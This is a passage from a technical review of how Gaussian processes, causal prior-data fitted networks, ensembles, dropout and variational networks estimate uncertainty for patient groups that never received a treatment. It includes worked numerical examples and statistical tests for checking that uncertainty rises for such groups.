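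In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) call this an explicit prior because the modeller directly chooses how the predicted function behaves away from the data. In an ensemble or a network with a prior on its weights, that behaviour is a by-product of other choices. After comparing all three methods on prostate cancer deaths, they recommend SNGP over the other two. They also list earlier clinical models that combine a network with a Gaussian process, including one that predicts first-onset heart failure, diabetes and depression from health records. These models predict what will happen to a patient, and a high variance means the patient is unlike the training patients in general.

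Never-treated groups can be harder for such a model to detect because the treatment is often one input among many, such as one of 34 in the prostate cancer data. A treated 85-year-old then differs from an untreated 85-year-old in only one input, and the training data contain many untreated 85-year-olds.

Suppose a single Gaussian process models both treated and untreated outcomes, each outcome function has a prior variance of 1, and the prior correlation between the treated and untreated values for the same kind of patient is 0.95. With unlimited records of untreated 85-year-olds and no similar treated patients, the variance of the treated outcome for an 85-year-old falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. For a patient unlike any in the records, such as the child at the adult hospital, it stays at 1.

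| Kind of patient | Variance of the treated outcome | Variance of the CATE |
|---|---|---|
| Many records of both options | 0 | 0 |
| Never treated, many untreated records | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Far from all the records | 1 | 0.10 |

A warning based on the treated outcome would be ten times stronger for the child than for the 85-year-old, and a threshold set on patients like the child could miss the never-treated group entirely. The variance of the CATE is about 0.10 for both patients, but that value comes almost entirely from the prior correlation, which plays the same role as the prior for d in the regression.

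### Networks trained on simulated data sets

Causal prior-data fitted networks take their prior from a simulator. They are transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes how they are trained. The simulator creates an invented world, with rules for patients' characteristics, who gets treated, and the outcome under each option. It then generates a data set from that world in which each patient has only one recorded outcome. The network receives this data set and a causal question about a new patient, and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers. Because the simulator can compute the true answer, training can adjust the network to give that answer a higher probability. After many rounds, the network approximates the posterior that Bayes' rule would give with the simulator as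 the prior. A hospital can then feed in its own records and get an answer in one pass, with no further training.

In theory, this suits never-treated groups well. Stith and colleagues point out that when the records fit two possible worlds equally well, the exact posterior stays spread over both, and only an intervention could narrow it. Its width depends on how much treated outcomes vary across the simulated worlds that fit the records.

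These networks differ in what they predict. Do-PFN (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) returns a distribution for the patient's outcome under a chosen treatment. CausalPFN returns one for the expected outcome, μ₁(x) or μ₀(x). CausalFM (*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2025) returns one for the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers also use TabPFN, a general network for tabular data, with the treatment as an ordinary input.

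| Network | What the distribution describes | Includes variation between similar patients? |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Outcome, given characteristics and treatment | Yes |
| Do-PFN | Outcome under a chosen treatment | Yes |
| CausalPFN | Expected outcome under a chosen treatment | Mostly no |
| CausalFM | Individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | Yes |

Only CausalPFN's output is close to the epistemic uncertainty that a warning needs. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* that even this output includes some variation from unrecorded characteristics. CausalPFN also gives separate distributions for the two expected outcomes but not for their difference, so a user who wants the variance of the CATE has to assume how the errors in the two are correlated.

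With the other networks, ordinary variation between patients can hide a rise in epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that outcomes of similar patients have a variance of 1 and that the epistemic variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25 in a never-treated group. The standard deviation of the whole distribution then rises only from 1.005 to 1.118, or about 11 percent, although the epistemic variance is 25 times larger.

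Talupula and Sharma (2026) write in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* that all existing causal prior-data fitted networks return only a point estimate, which is wrong for the networks in the table. Their own network for industrial time series adds a score for whether the data can identify an effect. They describe such scores as learned heuristics, not formal guarantees.

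### How well calibrated the simulated priors are

An interval is calibrated if, over many cases, it contains the truth at its stated rate. Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on 100 simulated data sets from each of six causal structures. Do-PFN's distributions were slightly too wide in the five structures where the records determine the effect. In the sixth, which had a hidden confounder, they were wide and correctly calibrated. This is encouraging because more records of the same kind can't determine the effect when there is a hidden confounder or when a group was never treated. However, the test did not involve never-treated groups, and Robertson and colleagues warn that performance depends on how well the simulator matches the real world.

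Danisman and colleagues retrained three causal networks to predict both of a patient's outcomes together. On the same six structures, this improved the score of the intervals for individual effects by 55 to 77 percent for two of the networks. The score penalizes wide intervals and intervals that miss the true effect. Part of the gain comes from using the simulator to learn how the two outcomes vary together in the same patient. The intervals also include variation between patients, so a better score does not mean they are a better warning about missing data.

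*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result about how much confounding the simulated training data contain. For each data set, it subtracts the raw difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients from the true average effect. This gap is far from zero when, for example, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, but it was concentrated around zero in 512 data sets of 10,000 patients from each simulator.

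A prior like this can pull the estimated effect towards the raw difference, even without hidden confounding. Melnychuk and colleagues call this error prior-induced confounding bias. Depending on the prior, the bias may never disappear, or it may shrink more slowly than the interval. An interval typically halves in width when the number of patients quadruples, so if the bias shrinks more slowly than that, the true effect will eventually fall outside the interval. Melnychuk and colleagues could not calculate the exact size of the bias for these networks, and they note that CausalPFN may already avoid much of it because its training included both potential outcomes.

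Their remedy uses the propensity score to correct the estimated average effect. They compared corrected and uncorrected versions on 77 benchmark data sets with simulated outcomes. For TabPFN, half the versions were corrected, and one of these came closest to a standard large-sample estimate in 71 percent of runs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For CausalPFN, two of the three versions were corrected, and one of these was the best calibrated in about 69 percent of data sets, close to the roughly 67 percent expected by chance. The correction seems useful for TabPFN but makes little difference to CausalPFN's calibration.

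It can't help with a never-treated group, because the formula divides by e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is zero for the hospital's over-80s, and the theory assumes the stricter version of overlap. It also applies only to the average effect over all patients, and Melnychuk and colleagues leave effects that differ between patients as an open problem.

### How the modeller's choices set the width

Where there are no data, the prior, the kernel and the way the records describe patients determine the width of an interval. The example of the hospital with one treated 55-year-old shows how much these choices matter. Each row below changes one setting of the original model, which had v = 1 and L = 10 years.

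| Change | Standard deviation of the treated outcome at 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Length scale of 30 years | 0.82 |
| Length scale of 100 years | 0.41 |
| Prior variance of 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Prior variance of 4 | 2.00 |
| Age recorded only as "50 or over" | 0.30 |

In the last row, the 55-year-old and the 85-year-old have the same record, so the model treats them as the same kind of patient and the warning disappears. A single outcome carries no information about the length scale, so the hospital can't use its records to choose between 10 years and 100.

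With more treated patients, the length scale can be estimated from the data, but only for the ages they cover. Suppose the hospital has treated so many patients aged 70 and 80 that it knows the average outcome at each age exactly. The variance at 85 is then about 0.15 with a length scale of 10 years and 0.015 with one of 20 years. If outcomes change slowly with age up to 80, fitting the length scale to the data will tend to favor the longer one, which gives a low variance for 85-year-olds. But doctors may have stopped giving the drug after 80 because they suspected that its effects change around that age, and a smooth trend among younger patients is only weak evidence against such a change.

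Zhu and colleagues tried a much broader prior for the length scale and the prior variance, as well as three other kernels, and their results barely changed. But these results were for the average effect over all patients, most of whom had comparable patients in the other group. A change in the width for a small group could easily go unnoticed in that average.

This check is harder to run on a causal prior-data fitted network. An analyst can change the length scale of a Gaussian process and refit it, but changing the simulator means retraining the network. Training Do-PFN took 48 hours on one graphics card, so its developers could compare several simulators, but a hospital using the finished network probably would not.

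A poorly chosen prior does less harm if the hospital only wants to rank predictions by how well the data support them. In the one-patient example, every combination of prior variance and length scale gives the 85-year-old a higher variance than the 60-year-old, so the AUROC would be the same even though the widths differ by a factor of almost five. But if age is recorded only as "50 or over", the two patients tie. With dozens of characteristics, the ranking also depends on how the model scales each one, since that determines which patients count as close.

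## Why ensembles and dropout can stay confident about unfamiliar patients

Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks make several predictions for the same patient and use the spread of those predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. Training pulls the predictions together where patients are plentiful, because it penalizes errors there, but it doesn't push them apart elsewhere. These methods also have no kernel that lets a modeler directly set how quickly uncertainty grows away from the data. Whether the predictions spread out for a never-treated group therefore depends on details such as the network's random starting weights and how it takes the treatment as an input.

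### Where the spread comes from

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies the inputs to each layer. Each member of an ensemble starts with different random weights, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training records. The members end up with different weights, so their predictions differ somewhat.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman point out in *Position* (2025) that an ensemble's spread reflects only the randomness in training. Every member sees the same patients, so the spread leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients from the same hospital. In a simulation, the researchers trained ten networks on each of 20 data sets from the same source and compared the spread of all 200 networks with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble's spread was too small, and so was the spread of ensembles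 whose members each trained on a random resample of the data.

Even the larger spread would miss some of the uncertainty about a never-treated group, because no sample of patients from the hospital with the age rule would include a treated 85-year-old.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version continues to do this at prediction time, running each patient through the network many times. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions c₁, c₂, … from its units, keeps each unit with probability q, and divides the contributions it keeps by q. If dropout acts only on this layer, the variance of the prediction is

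(1 − q)/q · (c₁² + c₂² + …).

The formula doesn't include the number of similar patients in the training data, so that number can affect the uncertainty only through the weights. Two kinds of patient with equally large contributions get the same uncertainty, even if one appears thousands of times in the records and the other never appears.

A variational network gives each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the data and penalizes them for moving away from the prior, and each prediction uses a random draw of the weights. Most such networks are factorized, meaning they treat the weights as independent. This greatly reduces computation but can remove uncertainty that should be there.

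Suppose a hospital always gives drugs A and B together. A linear model has one weight for each drug, both with a prior variance of 1, and the records are equivalent to a single measurement of the sum of the weights, with an error variance of 1/99. They don't show how the joint effect divides between the drugs. In the exact posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.50, but the errors nearly cancel in the sum. A factorized posterior treats the weights as independent and can't represent this cancellation, so it can keep the sum precise only by making both weights precise, each with a variance of 0.01. For the effect of drug A alone, which no patient has received without drug B, the exact standard deviation is 0.71 and the factorized one is 0.10.

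Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, analyse the same problem in the first layer of neural networks. When some combination of inputs never varies in the training data, the exact posterior keeps the prior for the corresponding combination of weights, but a factorized posterior generally can't. A related weakness, which Blattmann and colleagues describe citing earlier work, is that factorized posteriors understate the variance between well-separated clusters of data. A model trained only on patients in their forties and seventies might therefore be too confident about someone aged 58.

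### Members that extrapolate alike

Blattmann and colleagues note that nothing in separate training runs pushes the members of an ensemble toward different functions, and that very flexible networks often converge to similar solutions.

The usual type of unit, the ReLU, makes this worse beyond the data. It passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. If the risk among treated patients rises steadily between ages 60 and 80, the ensemble members will probably learn similar slopes and continue them to 85. Their predictions then agree for much the same reason that straight lines fitted to the same data stay close together outside it.

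Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a more general result for ReLU classifiers that covers ensembles and dropout. Under mild conditions, four common uncertainty scores, including the variance of the predicted probabilities and mutual information, approach fixed values as one input grows without limit. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so as one of a patient's recorded values keeps growing, the input eventually stays on a single piece. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then change linearly with that value, and the risk p approaches 0 or 1.

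In an invented example, an ensemble of three networks uses creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, to predict death. The networks calculate the log-odds of death as −2 plus 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 times the result, respectively. A clerk could enter a normal result of about 1 milligram per decilitre as 88, its value in micromoles per litre.

| Recorded creatinine | Predicted risks | Standard deviation of the risks | Standard deviation of the log-odds |
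|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.73, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 88 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 | 14 |

The mistyped record has the lowest uncertainty in the table when measured by the spread of the predicted risks. If one network in ten had a downward slope instead, its risk would approach 0 as the entry became more extreme, while the others approached 1, and the variance would level off at 0.09. The spread of the log-odds keeps growing, but the four scores in the theorem all use probabilities.

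On an artificial data set with two inputs, Ulmer and Cinà found that a single network, a network with dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had wide regions of constant confidence extending away from the data. These regions were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each member's weights towards a different random point. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) saw similar overconfidence when they inflated single measurements in intensive-care records. Most of the methods they tested also failed to detect patient groups withheld from training.

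All of this evidence concerns unfamiliar patients in general. The theorem requires an input that can grow without limit, so it does not apply to a treatment coded as 0 or 1. Ulmer and Cinà leave such inputs to future work.

### A treatment that nobody received

A yes-or-no treatment needs its own derivation. Consider a network with one input per drug, including a new drug that no patient in the records has taken. Its input t is 0 in every record. Unit j in the first layer computes

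zⱼ = (weighted sum of the other inputs) + uⱼ · t,

where uⱼ is the unit's weight for the new drug. Training changes a weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the total error E would change if the weight changed slightly:

gradient for uⱼ = sum over records of (∂E/∂zⱼ) · t = 0.

The gradient is 0 because t is 0 in every term. The records therefore never change uⱼ, however many of them there are.

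Only weight decay can change it. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step to prevent overfitting. With step size η and decay strength λ, plain gradient descent multiplies uⱼ by 1 − ηλ each time, so after n steps

uⱼ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · (starting value of uⱼ).

In the simple case of a network with one hidden layer whose units all stay active, the drug changes the log-odds by v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + …, where vⱼ is the weight on the output of unit j. A common scheme draws the starting weights with mean 0 and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 with 34 inputs. If the squares of the vⱼ add up to 1, the drug's effect also starts with a standard deviation of 0.24 across ensemble members. The table uses ηλ = 0.0001.

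| Training | Share of the starting weight left | Standard deviation of the drug's effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of steps, no weight decay | 1 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 steps | 0.007 | 0.002 |

After 50,000 steps, every member predicts almost exactly the same risk with the drug as without it. The ensemble estimates an effect of zero with near certainty, although nobody has ever taken the drug.

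Without weight decay, the members do disagree, but by an arbitrary amount. For a patient with a risk of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.24 in the log-odds corresponds to only about 0.05 in the risk. If the hospital recorded 588 inputs instead of 34, the same scheme would give the initial weights a standard deviation of 0.06. Recording more patient characteristics would then make the ensemble's predictions about an untested drug look more certain.

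Monte Carlo dropout has the same problem when the network trains with weight decay. Once the uⱼ are 0, switching off the same random subset of units for both predictions changes them by the same amount with and without the drug, so the variance of the estimated effect is exactly 0. With different subsets the variance would be positive, but it would come from the choice of subsets rather than from the drug.

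Izmailov and colleagues prove that if an input is always 0 in the training data and its weight is independent of the others in the prior, an exact Bayesian network's posterior for that weight equals its prior. Ordinary training with a prior centred on 0 instead moves the weight to 0, so the network ignores the input. Factorized variational networks can also keep the prior in this special case, because the uncertainty belongs to a single weight rather than a combination of weights. They should therefore give a better warning than an ensemble with strong weight decay when a patient receives a drug that nobody in the training data received.

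Izmailov and colleagues regard the exact network's behaviour as a defect, which makes sense for the photographs and handwritten digits they study. A corner pixel that was always black in training may be slightly grey in a noisy test image. The network should ignore that pixel, because multiplying it by a random weight spoils the prediction. On heavily pixelated photographs, a nearly exact Bayesian network classified 44 percent correctly and an ordinary network 69 percent, even though the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points better on clean photographs.

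The proposed fix is a prior that gives weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. It made the paper's image classifiers much more robust in most tests. Ignoring a noisy pixel is sensible, but the same prior would make the network predict with near certainty that the new drug has no effect.

Anchoring would be a better choice here. An anchored ensemble pulls each uⱼ towards a random value instead of 0, so the members keep disagreeing about the drug however long they train. The developer still has to choose how widely to scatter the random values, which is the same as choosing a prior. There may also be a small cost in accuracy. In predicting deaths in intensive care, Ulmer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.837 for an anchored ensemble and 0.847 for an ordinary one on one of their two data sets. (AUROC here measures how well a model ranks patients who died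 above patients who survived.)

An ordinary ensemble can strongly flag a kind of input missing from its training data. Yang and Li (2023), in *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction*, removed every molecule containing nitrogen from a collection of about 134,000 and trained 30 networks on the rest. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose sharply for molecules with nitrogen, especially for the nitrogen atoms. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also rose, although the data were no noisier than before. Yang and Li attribute this to the untrained nitrogen weights, which is what the derivation predicts when weight decay is weak or absent. The result may not carry over to patients, because nitrogen can change a molecule in several ways at once, whereas a new drug may change only one input.

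Some networks, instead of taking treatment as an input, pass every patient through shared layers and then through a separate branch for treated or untreated outcomes. If nobody received the drug, no layer of the treated branch gets a gradient from the data. Without weight decay, the branch remains a random function that differs between ensemble members. With enough decay, all its weights go to 0, and so do its log-odds, so it predicts a risk of 0.5 for everyone. All the members would then agree that the drug raises the risk of a patient whose untreated risk is 0.30 and lowers the risk of one whose untreated risk is 0.70.

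This mistake is easy to notice because a risk of exactly 0.5 for every treated patient looks wrong. When treatment is an input, the network returns ordinary-looking risks that differ from patient to patient, so errors are harder to notice.

### A treatment that one group never received

At the hospital with the age rule, many younger patients received the drug, so the treatment input t is 1 in their records and training updates its weights. As in the regression with the coefficient d, g is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for the rest. The records contain untreated patients from both age groups and treated patients from the younger group only. No input is always 0 and no weighted sum of g and t is constant, so neither of Izmailov and colleagues' results for the first layer applies.

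The missing combination can still appear deeper in the network. For example, a ReLU unit can compute g + t − 1 and replace negative results with 0.

| Patient | g | t | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, untreated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger, treated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Over 80, untreated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 80, treated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit outputs 0 for every training record, so the next layer's weight on it, which corresponds to d, does not affect the training error. Izmailov and colleagues call such units dead neurons and show that in an exact Bayesian network, given the weights of the earlier layers, the posterior for the next layer's weights on these units is the same as the prior. In an ensemble, the weight keeps its starting value or decays to 0.

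Disagreement among an ensemble's members about the over-80s therefore depends on whether they happen to contain units of this kind and whether weight decay has shrunk those units' weights to near zero. If it has, the prediction comes from units that the records did train. The members may then combine the learned effects of age and treatment in much the same way and all predict, for example, that people over 80 benefit as much as younger patients. The effect is the same as omitting the t·g term from the regression, although nobody chose to omit it.

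Fully separate networks for treated and untreated patients fail in another way. No treated patient is over 80, so g is always 0 in the treated network's training data. Enough weight decay removes g's influence, so every ensemble member predicts that a treated 85-year-old will do as well as a younger treated patient with an otherwise identical record. In the earlier example of a drug that does nothing, the ensemble would estimate the same false benefit of 2 as the separate Bayesian models, but with almost no uncertainty instead of a standard deviation of about 1.

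If the networks receive age in years, the treated network learns a trend between 60 and 80 and extends it to 85. If the two branches share their first layers, the untreated over-80s train the shared weights, and the treated branch receives representations of older patients that it was never trained on. Neither design guarantees that the ensemble members will disagree. We know of no experiment that compares these designs on a group that never received a treatment, so these conclusions rest on the derivations.

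### A comparison on prostate cancer records

Blattmann and colleagues compared an ensemble, a factorized variational network and SNGP, the network whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. They used records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer from an American cancer screening trial. The models predicted whether each man would die of the disease within 13 years of diagnosis, as 536 of them (7.0 percent) did. The ensemble had 500 networks, far more than the five or ten that developers often use, so having too few networks can't explain its results.

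The three models were equally good by the usual standards. Each had an AUROC of about 0.86 for predicting death and a calibration error of 0.011. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted risks and observed death rates.

Blattmann and colleagues then computed an epistemic score for each patient, the variance of the log-odds across plausible models. They sorted the patients by this score, split them into thirds, and measured the prediction error in each third using the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The error rose with the score for SNGP but fell for the ensemble and the variational network, so the predictions of those two models were better for patients with higher uncertainty scores.

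Their explanation is that the log-odds vary most when the risk is close to 0 or 1. For n similar patients with risk p, the variance of the estimated log-odds is roughly

1 / (n · p(1 − p)).

| Risk | Similar patients in the data | Variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 |

A hundred patients with a 1 percent risk give about the same score as four patients with a 50 percent risk. Most men in the study had a low risk of dying from prostate cancer, so predicting a low risk for them was usually right. A high score therefore often meant that a patient's outcome was easy to predict, not that the patient was unusual.

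We think the problem comes partly from the score. The formula in the table is a standard approximation for any estimated risk, so even an exact analysis would give a larger variance in the log-odds at extreme risks. Blattmann and colleagues considered measuring the spread of the risks instead but expected it to also be mixed with chance. With n similar patients, the variance of the estimated risk p is about p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5. Yang and Li also found that the two kinds of uncertainty mix, since adding noise to some of their chemical data could increase the disagreement within the ensemble.

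The patient data alone can't show whether SNGP measures lack of data, because unusual cancers may also be harder to predict. A score that follows rarity would then rise with error even if rarity didn't cause the error. Blattmann and colleagues therefore built an artificial data set with two inputs. The probability of the outcome changed steadily along one input and the density of the training data along the other, so label noise and sparsity were unrelated. They spread the test cases evenly over both inputs.

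On these data, SNGP's uncertainty score rose strongly where training cases were sparse and hardly responded to label noise. The scores of the ensemble and the variational network depended strongly on label noise and only weakly on how sparse the training cases were. SNGP's uncertain predictions also moved towards the overall average of 0.5, while the other two models predicted risks near 0 or 1 for many of the cases with their highest uncertainty scores.

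The study is good evidence that accurate, well-calibrated networks can have misleading epistemic scores, but much weaker evidence about never-treated groups. Blattmann and colleagues split the patients randomly into training and test sets, so both contained the same kinds of patients. They withheld no treatment group and did not measure treatment effects. Their conclusions come from one clinical task and one artificial data set, which they say is not enough to establish a final ranking of the methods.

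### Is epistemic uncertainty the right thing to measure?

A more basic objection is that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect OOD cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to assign, not where the input came from. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that the network uses to tell dogs from cats. A network can also be unsure how to label a familiar photograph that shows several objects. In one of their tests, common scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

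Li, Lu and colleagues apply the same argument to epistemic uncertainty. As a model is trained on more familiar data, the posterior over its weights narrows. With unlimited data, the model would be certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, so low epistemic uncertainty can't mean that an input is familiar. To illustrate, they trained an approximate Bayesian output layer to classify photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training photographs, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a network with a single set of weights.

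Jiménez and colleagues object that the estimates are incomplete. The spread of an ensemble leaves out variation between samples of patients, and it can't reveal an error that all the members share. They simulated a curve that was steep and nearly free of noise on one side, and flat and noisy on the other. Their ensemble failed to follow the steep part because of regularization, the family of training restrictions that includes weight decay. All the members made the same mistake there, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, and the error raised the aleatoric estimate as if it were noise. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. That seems right for never-treated groups too. If every member extends the benefit seen at 75 to people of 85, their agreement is not evidence that the benefit continues.

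The best reply to Li, Lu and colleagues is that a warning about a never-treated group is meant to show that evidence is missing, not where the patient comes from. The treated 85-year-old comes from the same hospital as everyone else in the records. A 70-year-old from another hospital may come from a different distribution, but needs no such warning if the records hold plenty of similar patients, both treated and untreated.

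Their argument about unlimited data also doesn't hold for every model. It requires familiar data to eventually determine all the weights, but Izmailov and colleagues' result shows that some weights can keep their prior however much familiar data is added. In the regression with a t·g term and a prior variance of 1 for d, a hundred times as many records would cut the variance of the treatment effect from 0.01 to about 0.0001 for younger patients, but only from 1.01 to about 1.0001 for the over-80s. The ratio between the two variances would grow from about 100 to about 10,000, so adding familiar data would make the never-treated group easier to identify.

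This reply works only if the model keeps some uncertainty that the records can't remove. Without the t·g term, the uncertainty vanishes for both groups, as Li, Lu and colleagues fear. The same happens in an ensemble if weight decay has shrunk the relevant units' weights to near zero. The reply also doesn't address the objection from Jiménez and colleagues, because a prior that is too narrow for d gives too little uncertainty however many records the hospital collects.

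## Testing whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar patients

The hospital with the age rule can't find out whether its model is too confident about treated 85-year-olds, because it has never treated one. A hospital that does treat people over 80 can create the same gap by removing its treated patients over 80 from the training data. It then trains the model and checks whether the model is more uncertain about these patients than about familiar ones. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a software package for uncertainty estimation, describes OOD detection as a standard task for evaluating uncertainty that researchers mostly use as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The test is simple to run, but a statistically significant result can come from a difference that is too small to be useful or unrelated to missing data.

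### Creating a gap on purpose

Suppose this second hospital has records for 4,000 patients, 400 of them over 80, and gave the drug to half the patients in each age group. Removing all 400 older patients from the training data would test the model on unfamiliar patients in general. Meijerink and colleagues did this with emergency patients in one test and planned admissions in another. Removing only the 200 treated patients over 80 would imitate a never-treated group, because the training data would still include 200 untreated patients in that age group.

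The test for a never-treated group has five steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis and its direction before training. Here it is that uncertainty about the treated outcome is higher for patients over 80 than for younger patients. Choose the uncertainty score and the smallest useful difference at the same time.
2. Set aside a random sample of younger patients for testing, and remove all treated patients over 80 from the training data.
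3. Train the model several times with different random seeds, without using the withheld patients to choose any settings.
4. Score the younger test patients and the withheld patients with the same trained models.
5. Report the size of the difference with an interval around it, and then a significance test.

The direction matters because uncertainty scores can be lower for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark of OOD detection on medical tables, cites earlier findings that some detectors do worse than random guessing on such data. An AUROC of 0.30 is evidence against the hypothesis, but a developer who had not fixed the direction in advance could reverse the score and report 0.70. Choosing the score after seeing the results creates a similar problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) found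 that mutual information worked best for detecting OOD cases while other measures did better at other tasks, so a developer who tries several measures can usually find one that gives a favourable result.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong when familiar patients are scarce. *Can Input Reconstruction Be Used to Directly Estimate Uncertainty* (Huet-Dastarac, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicts radiation doses for throat cancer. The scores for the 55 familiar patients came from eleven rounds of training, each with different patients held out. The scores for the ten OOD patients, whose tumours were elsewhere in the head and neck, came from only one trained model per method. Part of any difference between the groups could therefore come from the choice of model. Scoring the OOD patients with the models from all eleven rounds would have avoided this.

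Doctors chose to treat the withheld patients over 80, who are probably fitter than most people their age. They may resemble younger patients more than a typical 85-year-old does, which makes the gap harder to detect. A developer can check this by also holding out some untreated patients over 80 and having the model predict their outcomes under treatment.

Withheld patients' treated outcomes are on record, so the developer can check whether the model's errors are larger where its uncertainty is higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) includes such a check on 300 patients from an outside cohort. The rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error size was a moderate 0.32, and the most uncertain 30 percent of records contained about 61 percent of the misclassified ones. This result concerns unfamiliar patients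 in general, not specifically groups never given a treatment.

### Different patients or different treatments

The hypothesis in step 1 makes an unpaired comparison between different patients under the same treatment. With a model of treatment effects, the developer can also make a paired comparison by scoring the same patients once with the treatment input set to 0 and once with it set to 1. In a never-treated group, uncertainty should be higher with the drug than without it. A patient like the child at the adult hospital may show no such difference, because both predictions lack data. The paired comparison is therefore specific to gaps in treatment data.

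The table shows invented standard deviations of the predicted risk for six patients over 80. The last column ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs.

| Patient | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | 3 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 2 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.16 | +0.05 | 4 |
| E | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 | 5 |
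| F | 0.17 | 0.24 | +0.07 | 6 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test adds the ranks of the positive differences, which gives 20 out of a possible 21. If the treatment input made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and only 2 of the 64 possible patterns of signs would give a sum of 20 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. An unpaired test that treats the twelve numbers as coming from twelve patients gives a p-value of about 0.24, because the differences within patients are small compared with the differences between them.

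The paired comparison also needs a control. If the hospital had treated few patients of any age, treated outcomes would be more uncertain for everyone. The standard deviation rises by about 0.04 on average in the table. If it also rose by 0.03 for familiar younger patients, most of the rise would not be due to the gap. An unpaired test can control for this by comparing the change in standard deviation between the two groups, after it is calculated for every patient.

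### What each test assumes and detects

The Mann–Whitney test compares every OOD patient with every familiar one. Take four familiar patients with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD patients with scores of 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6. The OOD patients score higher in 2, 3, 4 and 4 pairs respectively, so the Mann–Whitney statistic U is 13. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

AUROC = U / (number of OOD patients × number of familiar patients) = 13/16 ≈ 0.81.

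Software usually calculates U from ranks. The OOD scores rank 3rd, 5th, 7th and 8th among all eight scores. These ranks add up to 23, and subtracting the lowest possible sum, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, gives U = 13.

There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scores as OOD, and 7 of them give a U of 13 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. An AUROC of 0.81 is compatible with chance with so few patients. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* notes that the Mann–Whitney test can never give a p-value below 0.05 with seven or fewer patients in total. This holds for the usual two-sided version, which counts differences in either direction.

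The other common tests address different hypotheses:

| Test | Patients | Assumes | Detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Different | Independent patients; near-normal scores or large groups | A difference in average scores |
| Mann–Whitney | Different | Independent patients | A tendency for one group to score higher |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Different | Independent patients | Any difference between the two distributions |
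| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Same, scored twice | Independent patients; symmetric differences | A typical difference above or below zero |
| Permutation | Either | Interchangeable labels if there is no real difference | Whatever the chosen statistic measures |

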